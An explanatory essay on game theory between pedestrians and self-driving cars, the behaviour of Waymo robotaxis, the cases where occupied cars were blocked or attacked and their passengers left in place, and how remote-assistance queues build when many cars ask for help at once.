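Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, applied the game of Chicken to streets in a paper that UC Santa Cruz announced in October 2016 and that appeared in a journal issue in 2018. He compared two versions of what he called crosswalk chicken. According to *driving change*, a UC Santa Cruz article about the work, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car and wins.

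Pedestrians' beliefs explain why they treat self-driving cars differently more than the cars' payoffs do. The risk that a human driver is drunk, distracted or angry keeps people on the curb, and a self-driving car removes most of that deterrent. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball wrote that pedestrians "can cross with impunity" as long as the car has enough distance to brake. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. He also noted that a good way to win at Chicken is to prefer death to losing, and no carmaker can offer a car that behaves that way.

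Millard-Ball saw potential benefits in this as well as problems. A city could accept it and design streets for people on foot, where cars move slowly and often have to wait. Or it could protect traffic with fences and jaywalking enforcement, which would make walking worse than it is now.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model similar reasoning as a game with explicit payoffs. A cyclist at a zebra crossing can tell whether the oncoming car is autonomous, and can yield, dismount and walk, or ride across. In the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist always rides across in front of an autonomous car, but yields to a human driver about 94% of the time. The human driver refuses to stop in fewer than 3% of encounters, but that is enough to keep most cyclists waiting because being hit is so much worse than a short delay.

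Simulated collisions fell as the share of autonomous cars rose, so the bold cyclists were also safer. Michieli and Badia then added a fine for crossing out of turn and adjusted the other payoffs to match. This left only one equilibrium, in which the cyclist yields and the car goes. In the model, then, law can replace the fear of being hit. But the modeled fine was certain, and everyone knew about it. Real jaywalking fines are far from certain, although the cameras on autonomous cars could make them more so.

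These models assume much of what they conclude. Michieli and Badia chose payoffs that made stopping always best for the autonomous car, and the cyclist in their model knew this. Millard-Ball had not yet tested the theory on a real self-driving car when the university article appeared. The models show that exploiting the car is rational for someone who cares only about time and safety, but they don't show how many people are like that.

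### Sequential Chicken

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned Chicken into a method that a car could use to choose its speed. Their model, Sequential Chicken, splits an encounter into short turns. The car is *y* squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. On each turn *t*, both choose at the same moment between SLOW, which moves them one square, and FAST, which moves them two. Their choices lead to one of four new games:

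| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1, *t*+1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2, *t*+1) |
| Car FAST | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1, *t*+1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2, *t*+1) |

Here *v* is a pair of numbers giving the outcome each side can expect if both play well from that position. The value of the current position, *v*(*y*, *x*, *t*), is the equilibrium value of this table. Each entry depends on a later table, so the computer starts at the end and works backward.

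If both players are within the last two squares at the end, each receives the collision penalty, *U*crash. The collision zone is two squares long so that a FAST move cannot jump over it. If one player has already passed, the other has lost only some time. Neither player may stop completely, steer around the other or wave. If stopping were allowed, two players that kept yielding could wait forever and the calculation would never finish.

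If the two sides have equal costs and start level, each yields with low probability at first, and this probability rises toward 1/2 as they get closer. It does not rise to 1 because if both slow down, they are still level and still heading for a collision. Exactly one must slow, and tossing a coin is the best way to achieve that without communicating. Once only one slows, the tie is broken and both can go FAST for the rest of the encounter. If both tossed a fair coin on every turn, only one tie in 1,024 would last beyond ten turns.

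The car must keep some chance of not yielding right up to the last turn before a collision. If it were certain to yield on that turn, a pedestrian who knew this would have no reason to yield then, or on the turn before, and so on back to the curb. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain the same logic in their account of brinkmanship, an idea they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a rule for responding that would hurt both sides if carried out. In brinkmanship, a small risk of disaster can succeed where nobody would believe a threat of certain disaster.

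In reality, a collision between a car and a person does far less harm to the car. When the model in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) includes this difference, the weaker side yields more often. Camara and Fox add that buying a heavy SUV can therefore be rational for drivers in a hurry, as long as everyone else doesn't buy one too.

### What happened when people played against a real car

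*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a physical autonomous vehicle and human subjects. The small one-person vehicle had a camera that tracked anyone approaching from the right. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were due to reach the point where their paths crossed at about the same time, the software solved the game and picked full speed or half speed for the next half second. It treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds.

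Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. Soni and Fox told them that the vehicle would sometimes try to pass first, as a human driver would. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 meters per second, much slower than walking pace. The pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third or a quarter of their usual speed. A researcher sat in the vehicle holding down a switch that would cut the motors if released.

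The tracking produced 5,773 data points, including 572 conflicts, or moments when the pedestrian and vehicle were likely to collide if neither changed speed. The pedestrian went first in 57% of conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. In 26%, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. Pedestrians rarely yielded when they were 4 meters from the crossing point, but almost all had yielded by the time they were close to it, much as the model predicts.

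The 57% does not show how often pedestrians would beat such a car on a street. The researcher started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further back after each loss. This produced the many close contests the study needed, but it also pushed the result toward an even split. No group faced a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment also can't show how much time the threat saved or whether constant yielding would have made people bolder.

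More surprisingly, the collision cost that best fitted the pedestrians' behavior was only 3 seconds, which implies that they would rather be hit than wait 5 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for real traffic. They suggest that people knew a bump at such low speed would do little harm, and that the model's "collision" also included near misses. Earlier experiments had shown that the collision cost depends heavily on the setting. According to Camara and Fox, pairs of people walking toward each other in a laboratory also behaved as if it were about 3 seconds, while people facing a virtual car in a headset behaved as if it were close to infinite.

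The researcher in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Afterward, the subjects involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without this safety feature. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a small, direct example of people taking more risk *because* they knew something would stop the vehicle, as the theory predicts.

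### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

An older experiment, by Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, included a car that always yielded. In an online game, a person and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents in each of 20 rounds, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

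The 18 players in the control group met a cautious self-driving car that backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the 37 players in the experimental group, the car also backed off, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the player for 18 seconds, honking throughout. If the player then respected the right of way, the car cooperated again.

Cooper and colleagues calculated the length of the delay using a Stackelberg game, in which one side, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The leader normally picks the strategy that earns it the most, which here would have meant always bullying the player. Instead, the researchers had the car maximize its own score among the strategies that held the player's earnings for the round to 2 cents or less. They called this a Stackelberg punishment. Blocking the bridge forever would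 have been the harshest punishment, but it would also have kept the car from finishing its own trip.

About 15% of players in each group never bullied the car. Among those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the experimental group. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0016). One control player wrote of doing whatever was needed to win because the other car was "completely submissive". In the control group, 91% said the car had driven fairly, but only 32% said the same of their own driving. Many of them evidently knew they were taking advantage.

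The stakes were a few cents and nobody could get hurt, so the rate of bullying is probably a poor guide to what would happen on real roads. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the honking. But it shows that people quickly find and use a guaranteed concession when they gain from it.

The punishment would be hard to use on a street. It worked in the game because the same player met the same car one round later. A pedestrian may never meet the same robotaxi again, so the operator would have to recognize people across its whole fleet, which raises privacy problems. Blocking a road for 18 seconds would also punish the robotaxi's passengers and every driver behind the offender.

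### Do people do this on real streets?

The evidence that people exploit yielding at scale is thin. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model to support the claim that pedestrians "may" take advantage of cautious vehicles. Soni and Fox cite the same video analysis for the stronger claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front at any time. Of the three sources, only the video records what people did around actual vehicles.

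Survey results are consistent with the theory. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians react to automated trucks, summarizes an Australian survey of 493 people by Zhao and colleagues. Respondents reported a higher intention to cross in risky situations in front of autonomous vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, and considered it less risky. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted autonomous vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. People's answers about imaginary crossings may not match what they do when a real car is approaching.

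Experiments with money suggest that not fearing a collision is only one reason people take advantage of a vehicle that always yields. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played cooperation games with either a human or an AI partner. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, but they were more willing to exploit it when it did. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), the study's senior author, Ophelia Deroy, warned that autonomous cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

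But whether people exploit a cooperative machine depends on who they are and how the machine behaves. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people do not exploit cooperative machines everywhere, so local norms seem to matter. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people cooperated as well with fair AI agents as with other people, but not with selfish or altruistic agents. A car that always yields resembles the altruistic agent, so a car that insisted on its turn and respected everyone else's might get more cooperation without threatening anyone, although the study did not test road crossings.

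Waymo's growth is a reason to doubt the extreme prediction. According to the company, its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas by December 2025, which would have been impossible if every pedestrian had stepped in front of them. Several things probably restrain people. Most are going somewhere and don't want to obstruct a car. Many stop at the curb out of habit, and others would be embarrassed to hold up a passenger. The law also deters some people, but it often favors pedestrians, and those who use a marked crosswalk aren't exploiting anything.

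Lack of practice also holds people back. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* compares locals in Rome, who cross calmly through the traffic because they have learned what drivers there will do, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash. In most cities, people have not yet learned what robotaxis will do. Low rates of exploitation today are therefore weak evidence of how often people would exploit the cars in a city where most drive themselves. A pedestrian who can't tell which cars are autonomous also still has to allow for the occasional bad driver.

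Even widespread queue-jumping would be different from an attack on an occupied car. A game of chicken in which the players compete to save time describes people who want to get past, and they leave once they have crossed. Someone who wants to trap a passenger benefits from the delay itself, so a small risk or a fine may do little to deter them.

### May a car threaten people?

If exploitation did become common, Sequential Chicken would recommend a small, deliberate chance of not yielding. With realistic stakes, that chance could be tiny. If a pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision and loses 5 seconds by yielding, the car in the one-shot game needs to go only 5 times in a million. If the same values apply to the car's side, both go in about one encounter in 40 billion. A city with a million contested crossings a day would have one such collision about every 110 years.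 Human drivers impose a much larger risk, mostly unintentionally.

But this depends on pedestrians also playing the game. A child who runs into the road without looking goes every time, and so does a drunk person or someone who can't see the car. Their chance of being hit is one in 200,000 per encounter. The threat can't deter them because they are unaware of it, so the people least able to respond to it would suffer most of the harm.

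Camara and Fox also raise a legal difficulty. If a car hits and kills someone because its engineers programmed it to hit people occasionally, a court might regard the death as premeditated, and therefore murder rather than manslaughter. They add that engineers have almost no precedent for a civilian system that deliberately harms members of the public, even to benefit a larger number. The UK Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered the model in 2019 in its work on autonomous vehicles. The legal objection seems decisive for collisions, because it is hard to imagine a regulator approving a car programmed to hit people, however rarely.

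The mathematics works with any penalty to the pedestrian, not just a collision, and a milder penalty can be applied more often. Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, and cite reports that Hubei province in China had sprayed jaywalkers with water, but they prefer to use personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall described zones around the body in which the presence of others feels increasingly uncomfortable, with the personal zone extending from 0.45 to 1.2 meters. A car could creep close enough to make an obstructive pedestrian uneasy while still being able to stop.

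To make this precise, they divide the distance between a car and a pedestrian into three zones. In the crash zone, the car can no longer stop in time. In the escape zone, which is furthest away, the pedestrian can get clear without any help from the car. Between them lies the trust zone, where the pedestrian can't get clear alone but the car can still brake. The boundaries are roughly

*d*crash = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) and *d*escape = *vw*/*u*

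where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the grip of its tires, *g* gravity, *w* the car's width and *u* the pedestrian's speed. For a car 2 meters wide at 30 km/h, with a half-second reaction time and good grip (*μ* = 0.7), the crash zone ends at about 9 meters. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second is in the trust zone from there to about 12 meters. If the reaction time falls to 0.2 seconds, the crash zone shrinks to under 7 meters, so a faster-reacting car also gives people more room to step out safely.

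Soni and Fox's results give some support to the idea that people yield to protect their personal space. A bump at 0.2 meters per second would hardly have hurt, yet nearly everyone who got into a conflict close to the vehicle gave way. The instructions may explain part of this, because they counted an emergency stop as a failed crossing.

Driving close to people to discourage them from taking advantage of the car may not work for long. A close approach is unpleasant mainly because the person isn't certain that the car will stop. If people come to trust the brakes completely, the discomfort may fade, and they will take advantage of the car again. Driving closer also leaves less room for error if a sensor misjudges the distance or the road is wet, so a threat that is supposed to be harmless would sometimes cause a collision.

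### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, meanwhile, has made its cars less deferential without adopting anything like a threat. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company's cars in San Francisco, once known for extreme politeness, had begun to drive more like humans. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in such a busy city. He said that overly passive cars become disruptive.

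Other drivers had noticed how readily Waymos used to yield. Bindley said in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn, and it will cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. One passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, had avoided taking Waymos downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now finds that they maneuver as well as an Uber driver.

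This is probably the best field evidence that constant yielding causes problems, since a company with good reason to appear cautious decided that its cars were too passive. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because Ludwick's complaint was about disruption in heavy traffic, which a car can cause even among considerate drivers. Waymo has not published figures on how often people cut in front of its cars, before or after the change.

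The change also leaves the most exploitable default in place. Taking its turn at a stop sign keeps a car from giving way to others who have no better claim to the road, but none of the reported changes involves driving at a person who stays in the car's path. A pedestrian named Marc Schreiber told Bindley he was startled when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. But the car waited until he had passed, and it would presumably have kept waiting if he had stood still.

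Assertive driving also has risks. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not then allow them to cite a car without a driver. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, and has reported that they have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, June 2026) summarized a CNN investigation that described close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists. It did not link them to the more assertive driving, and without a count of close calls from before the cars became more assertive, nobody outside the company can tell whether they have become more common.

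## What happens to passengers when the car will not move?

Since early 2024, people on the street have blocked, followed or attacked several Waymo robotaxis with passengers inside. The passengers could usually reach the company's staff, but they couldn't drive the car, and the staff didn't drive it away from an attacker in any of the cases below. The reported injuries have been minor. Much of the evidence comes from the passengers, and some of their accounts are better supported than others.

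### Attacks on occupied cars

On a night of heavy rain in February 2024, Robert Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into a Waymo ride in San Francisco when someone tried to cover the car's sensors just as the light turned green (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). Scott Moura, a Berkeley transport researcher, compared blocking the sensors to blindfolding a driver. Moreno pressed the support button, and Waymo's staff talked to the couple. The person wandered off a few minutes later.

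Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state, contains the company's passenger safety plan, which now has an explicit rule for sensor tampering. When the car detects that someone has manipulated its external sensors, it comes to a safe stop, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed. The rule appears alongside a warning that riders can lose their accounts for touching the equipment, but a stranger outside the car can trigger the same response.

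In September 2024, a man stood in front of Amina V.'s Waymo while it was stopped at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco. He left and came back with a second man, and they demanded her phone number while she asked them to get out of the way. The car did not move because they were in its path. She told KQED that this lasted a few minutes and that the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. After the men left, the car still didn't move until she pressed the support button. Support staff, who had seen the men through the car's cameras, asked whether she needed the police, and she said no.

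That last delay suggests that the car had switched from yielding to waiting for help, so the men kept it stopped for longer than they stood there.

A red light can also keep a car from moving. One night in October 2024, a man tried to get into a Waymo waiting at a light in San Francisco, knocked on the window and briefly showed what looked like a knife before walking away. The passenger, Elliot, told The Washington Post that it was over too quickly to call anyone (*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form*). He wished someone could have hit the gas, although a human driver would have had to run the light to do it.

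The Washington Post also spoke to Stephanie, whose car never stopped. Several young men in another car followed her and her sister late one evening, honking and shouting, while the Waymo drove on toward her home. She didn't know how to change its path. Riders and support staff can change the destination or have the car pull over, but a Waymo spokesman said the staff could not redirect a vehicle's specific route. A 911 dispatcher told her they couldn't send police to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when she was about a minute from home. A human driver would probably have turned off the route well before that, so sticking to a route can also endanger a passenger.

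In Los Angeles the following May, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author. They forced it to stop, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. After about five minutes they rode away. He told a reporter, in an article reprinted by The Star, that he had felt safe inside, partly because the car's cameras were recording the men. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet.

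Doug Fulop was one of three passengers in a Waymo car that a man attacked for six minutes in San Francisco in January 2026. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and tried to open its locked doors. Fulop believes the man would have broken through if he had kept punching the same window. The passengers called 911 and Waymo. Waymo's staff stayed on the line but refused to direct the car away. The police arrived shortly after the car got away.

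The worst reported attack came on May 9, 2026, at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco, when two men stopped a Waymo with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, which draws on a San Francisco Chronicle report, the car stayed still after one man grabbed its bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Barmann adds that Watson was unable to honk the horn during the attack, which lasted roughly ten minutes. Waymo had told the state in January that riders in an unsafe situation might get a prompt to sound the horn from the screen or the app, but either Watson got no such prompt or it didn't help him.

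| Case | Confirmed by video, police or Waymo | Known only from the rider |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno, February 2024 | Waymo commented on the incident without disputing it | How the person interfered with the sensors, and for how long |
| Amina V., September 2024 | Two men blocked the car and asked for her number | The length of the delay, and that the car stayed put after they left |
| Elliot, October 2024 | A man at the window showed an apparent knife | That there was no time to call for help |
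| Stephanie, late 2024 | Waymo confirmed the incident | The details of the pursuit and the 911 call |
| Sorman-Nilsson, May 2025 | Nothing public | The whole event |
| Fulop, January 2026 | A police report supported his account, and Waymo said its staff stayed on the phone | What the staff told him about moving the car |
| Watson, May 2026 | Police classified it as malicious mischief | The length of the attack, and the staff's refusal to move the car |

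The staff's refusal to move the car matters most, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the riders. But Fulop and Watson described much the same refusal four months apart, and Waymo's reported response to Fulop's complaint did not dispute it.

Footage from the car's cameras could answer most of these questions, but Waymo controls it. The company declined to give Stephanie the video that might have shown her pursuers' license plate, and it also refused Watson's request. Waymo says it responds to lawful requests from investigators. According to Barmann, however, the police can't seek a warrant for Watson's footage unless Waymo, as owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges.

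### Why a door that opens may not be a way out

Waymo's standard answer to passengers who say they were trapped is that the doors open from the inside. Becky Navarro and her companions said that their Waymo stopped on the MoPac Expressway in Austin, Texas, in 2025 and would not move or let them out. No attacker was involved. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes Navarro's video, in which she argues with a support agent while the screen asks the passengers to exit and a voice repeatedly warns of approaching vehicles.

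Waymo gave a very different account. It said the passengers had pressed the "pull over" button and the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. It also said they could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Navarro said the door unlocked only after she threatened to go live on TikTok. Waymo replied that its staff never unlocked it remotely.

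Both accounts of the door may be honest. A frightened passenger who pulls a handle once and finds the door still shut could easily conclude that it is locked. The voice may have been Waymo's dooring alert, which warns passengers opening a door when a cyclist, scooter or other road user is close to it. If so, the passengers were told to leave and warned about leaving at the same time, which would help explain why they argued with the agent instead.

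Even if Waymo is right about every detail, danger outside can trap passengers in a car with unlocked doors. Fulop decided against running because the man threatening to kill him was trying to get in. After the incident with the covered sensors, Waymo itself told Moreno that riders should remain in the car until a team member arrives, unless they urgently need to get out.

Passengers who get out can also lose the protection of the car. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* relays a bystander's account of men jumping on and off a stopped Waymo in San Francisco. The women inside got out, and the car then locked them out.

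Traffic creates the same difficulty, as it did for Lu Guanggu on the elevated road in Wuhan. A sidewalk makes a big difference, so the disagreement about where the Austin car stopped matters more than the one about the handle. Passengers who are blind or have difficulty walking may also be unable to use an exit that is adequate for others.

### Attacks on empty cars

Some people exploit the same defaults to hurt the company. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods to protest the expansion of robotaxis. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and burned it out by setting off fireworks inside (Fortune, 2024). People set several more Waymos on fire during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

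These attacks support the cautious default, because an empty car is replaceable and injuring someone to save it would be indefensible. The passengers in an occupied car may be in as much danger as the people around it, so the same reasoning doesn't settle what that car should do. Police and prosecutors also have to distinguish attacks on empty cars from attacks on occupied ones. A San Francisco man faced a felony vandalism charge in 2025 over four attacks on Waymo vehicles. Police labeled the attack on Watson's car "malicious mischief", which describes the damage to property but not what happened to the man inside.

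### Why Waymo keeps the car still

Waymo has three main reasons for its policy: moving the car near a person could injure them, locked doors protect the passengers, and attacks are rare. The first is hard to dismiss, because a man punching a side window may have his feet next to a wheel, and a man holding the bumper is already in the car's path. Staff watching through cameras can't be sure that nobody else is close to the car. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a car misjudged where a pedestrian was, then moved and dragged her.

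Even with good judgment, the staff or the software would also mistake many bystanders for attackers. Suppose that for every real attack, a thousand people stand close to an occupied Waymo for innocent reasons, such as a drunk friend saying goodbye or a tourist taking a photograph. If 1% of these people were mistaken for attackers, there would be ten false alarms for every real attack. Most would end harmlessly if the car crept away, but a policy of accelerating hard would probably injure more bystanders than it saved passengers.

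The evidence that locked doors protect passengers is mixed. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF found no reports of robotaxi passengers being violently assaulted or robbed, and no attacker in the cases above is known to have got inside. Sorman-Nilsson's attackers gave up at the doors, but the men who attacked Watson's car smashed its windows. Locked doors only delay a determined attacker, so the protection depends on help arriving quickly. Waymo says it typically answers riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds, but the person who answers can't remove the attacker.

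The staff can still help the car route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn. They can play messages through outside speakers, such as a request for more space or a warning that the authorities are on their way. They can call the police and let an officer drive the car manually. If the trip can't continue, they can send another Waymo. Most of these measures depend on the attacker backing off or on someone else arriving. Asking for more space might have worked on the men who wanted Amina V.'s number, but it's hard to imagine it working on the man who threatened Fulop.

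According to its filing, Waymo also has specialist staff who may remotely move a car a very short distance at very low speed, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. So the company has accepted that moving a car remotely is sometimes safer than leaving it where it is. Waymo can fairly object that there is usually nobody standing next to a car on a freeway. But its ability to move cars remotely still weakens any claim that the technology prevents staff from helping, at least when the attacker is at the side of the car and the road ahead is clear.

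Waymo is quicker to use its control over a car when the passengers are the problem. It disabled a car and alerted the police when two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it, according to Neuman (2026) in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. This is consistent, because stopping a car is much less dangerous than moving one through people, but it means that remote staff can end a ride far more easily than they can get passengers out of trouble.

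### What a human driver could do

A human driver has more options, including some that are normally illegal. In California, as in most places, someone who reasonably believes they are in imminent danger may use the force reasonably needed to defend themselves or others. Because driving a car at a person can kill, it would usually be justified only by a threat of death or serious injury. A driver would have a strong argument for doing it if an attacker was breaking the windows and threatening to kill everyone inside, but almost none if the men blocking the car were asking a passenger for her phone number. In that case, the driver would have to wait for the men to move or find a way around them.

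A human driver might try to get away without hitting anyone by reversing, mounting an empty curb, running a red light on a deserted street or honking. They might also creep forward to pressure the person in front to move. An attacker can't count on a human driver to wait the way he can count on a Waymo to.

Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that passengers can't order a robotaxi to break traffic rules, for instance by driving at someone in self-defense. He told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are also "the captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens to it. A human driver can notice that a pursuer has made the same three turns and decide not to go home. No one fills that role in a robotaxi. The software does the driving, and a support agent talks to the passenger. The passenger understands the danger best but can only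 change the destination or ask the car to pull over.

Koopman doubts that call-center staff could simply take over, because working out what is happening would probably take them longer than the passenger has. That is a good objection for an attack like the one on Elliot, which lasted only moments. It's less convincing for attacks of six and ten minutes, during which the staff were already on the phone. (Whether a car should have an escape mode, and who should control it, is a question for the later discussion of remedies.)

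Human drivers can be dangerous too. Some harass their passengers, and a frightened driver may run over a bystander. Amina V. wrote that she had felt like a sitting duck but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had made her uncomfortable or watched videos at the wheel. Another passenger, Madelline, panicked a little when two other drivers blocked an intersection during a fight at 2 a.m. and her Waymo waited, but she also preferred Waymo to Uber and Lyft. By November 2026, Waymo was using women's safety to advertise its taxis. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) describes the reporter's unease with this pitch. The pitch may be right overall, but a passenger who is much less likely to face a threat in a robotaxi may still be worse off if she does face one.

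### How rare are these attacks?

Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" in 2024 and the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence" in 2026. Platform Aeronaut, which compiles filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), counts at least 8.1 million Waymo trips in California in the first half of 2026. Two of the attacks described above happened in that period, or about one for every 4 million trips.

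That is certainly too low, since it counts only attacks that made the news. If the press hears of one in a hundred, the rate would be about one in 40,000 trips, or more than 30 attacks a month across California. Someone who took four rides a week would have about a 0.5% chance of experiencing one in a year. Many people would call that rare, but a company would need a good plan for attacks that happened every day. If the rate per trip stays the same, the number of attacks will rise with the number of rides. Waymo provided about 100,000 rides a week in October 2024 and more than 450,000 by January 2026.

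Better figures should exist, because in November 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered companies to report the type, time and location of each claim of assault or harassment, in addition to the totals they already reported. It reasoned that these details might reveal problems before a more serious incident occurred. But companies can ask for confidentiality. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, a page last updated in April 2024, shows that Waymo and Cruise had done so for parts of their reports, and that the public versions redacted those parts while the confidentiality claims were under review. Platform Aeronaut warns that the filings can still have fields or even whole tables redacted.

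The closest published figure is in Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which puts Waymo's complaint rate at 13 per 100,000 completed trips in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 480 complaints. This doesn't answer the question, because complaints can be about anything from customer service to a bad drop-off, and the total may exclude harassment and assault, which the commission's reporting rules list separately. A count of blocked or attacked cars with riders aboard, and how long each was stuck, would show whether Waymo's description is fair. The company must already have most of this information, since it records every contact with its support staff.

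### What has changed since July 2026?

Waymo's published rules for moving near people did not visibly change after the attack on Watson became public in July 2026. The main official decision since then is the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), in which commission staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan on August 14. Waymo needed this approval to expand into more of California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The state requires every such plan to explain how the company will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the vehicle, and gives "hostile individuals" as an example.

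Waymo's plan lists vandalism by hostile people among the dangers it prepares for. It describes the messages outside the car, the horn and a button for urgent help, but it doesn't commit staff to moving a car away from an attacker or explain when they would refuse to.

Nobody raised this issue in the review. Waymo filed the plan in January, the same month as the attack on Fulop. On May 1, the commission's staff asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety during large disruptions. Waymo addressed those two subjects in its reply on May 15, six days after the attack on Watson. The only formal protests came from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee, which objected to blocked streets, lost taxi jobs and the lack of local control. The staff ruled that these were policy objections, which are not valid grounds for a protest.

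The approval means the staff found the plan complete under the commission's requirements. The review did not cover whether a passenger under attack would be better off if the car moved. The CPUC says broader questions about autonomous vehicle policy belong in a separate rulemaking, which was still under way in August. Fulop has said he would avoid taking Waymos at night unless the company stops leaving passengers in place when someone threatens them.

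## What happens when stopped vehicles wait for human help and many ask at once?

A robotaxi can request human advice when its software has low confidence about how to continue, and it usually gets an answer quickly because few other cars need help at the same time. When one event makes many cars request help at once, they all wait for the same small staff, often stopped in the road. This happened to Waymo's cars during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, and an ambulance, a fire crew and several transit vehicles got stuck behind them.

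### A shared pool of helpers

When a Waymo can't decide what to do, it automatically contacts remote assistance and typically proceeds once it has an answer, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, describes the help as approvals and clarifications for difficult or confusing situations.

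That month, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Sharing assistants among many cars makes sense because a person watching a single car would have nothing to do for most of the day. A bank similarly keeps enough cash for an ordinary day's withdrawals but not enough to pay every depositor at once. Both arrangements depend on requests being unrelated to each other. A Waymo behind a double-parked truck in Phoenix and another at a construction site in Los Angeles will rarely ask for help in the same minute, but two Waymos in the same blackout may well.

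Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the companies have. None of the seven told Markey how often their assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A car that gets no answer from the control room can fail closed by waiting, as Waymo's cars did at dark traffic lights in December 2025. Every delay in the control room then also delays traffic on the street. The car could instead fail open by proceeding on its own judgment, but this removes the protection of a human check just when conditions are unusual.

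### How a queue builds

Suppose 15 assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. Normally 20 requests come in each minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Then many cars meet a situation they can't handle, and requests jump to 60 a minute.

If *λ* is the number of requests a minute, *μ* the number the staff can answer and *t* the minutes since the surge began, then

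cars waiting = (*λ* − *μ*) × *t*

wait for the newest car = (*λ* − *μ*) × *t* / *μ*

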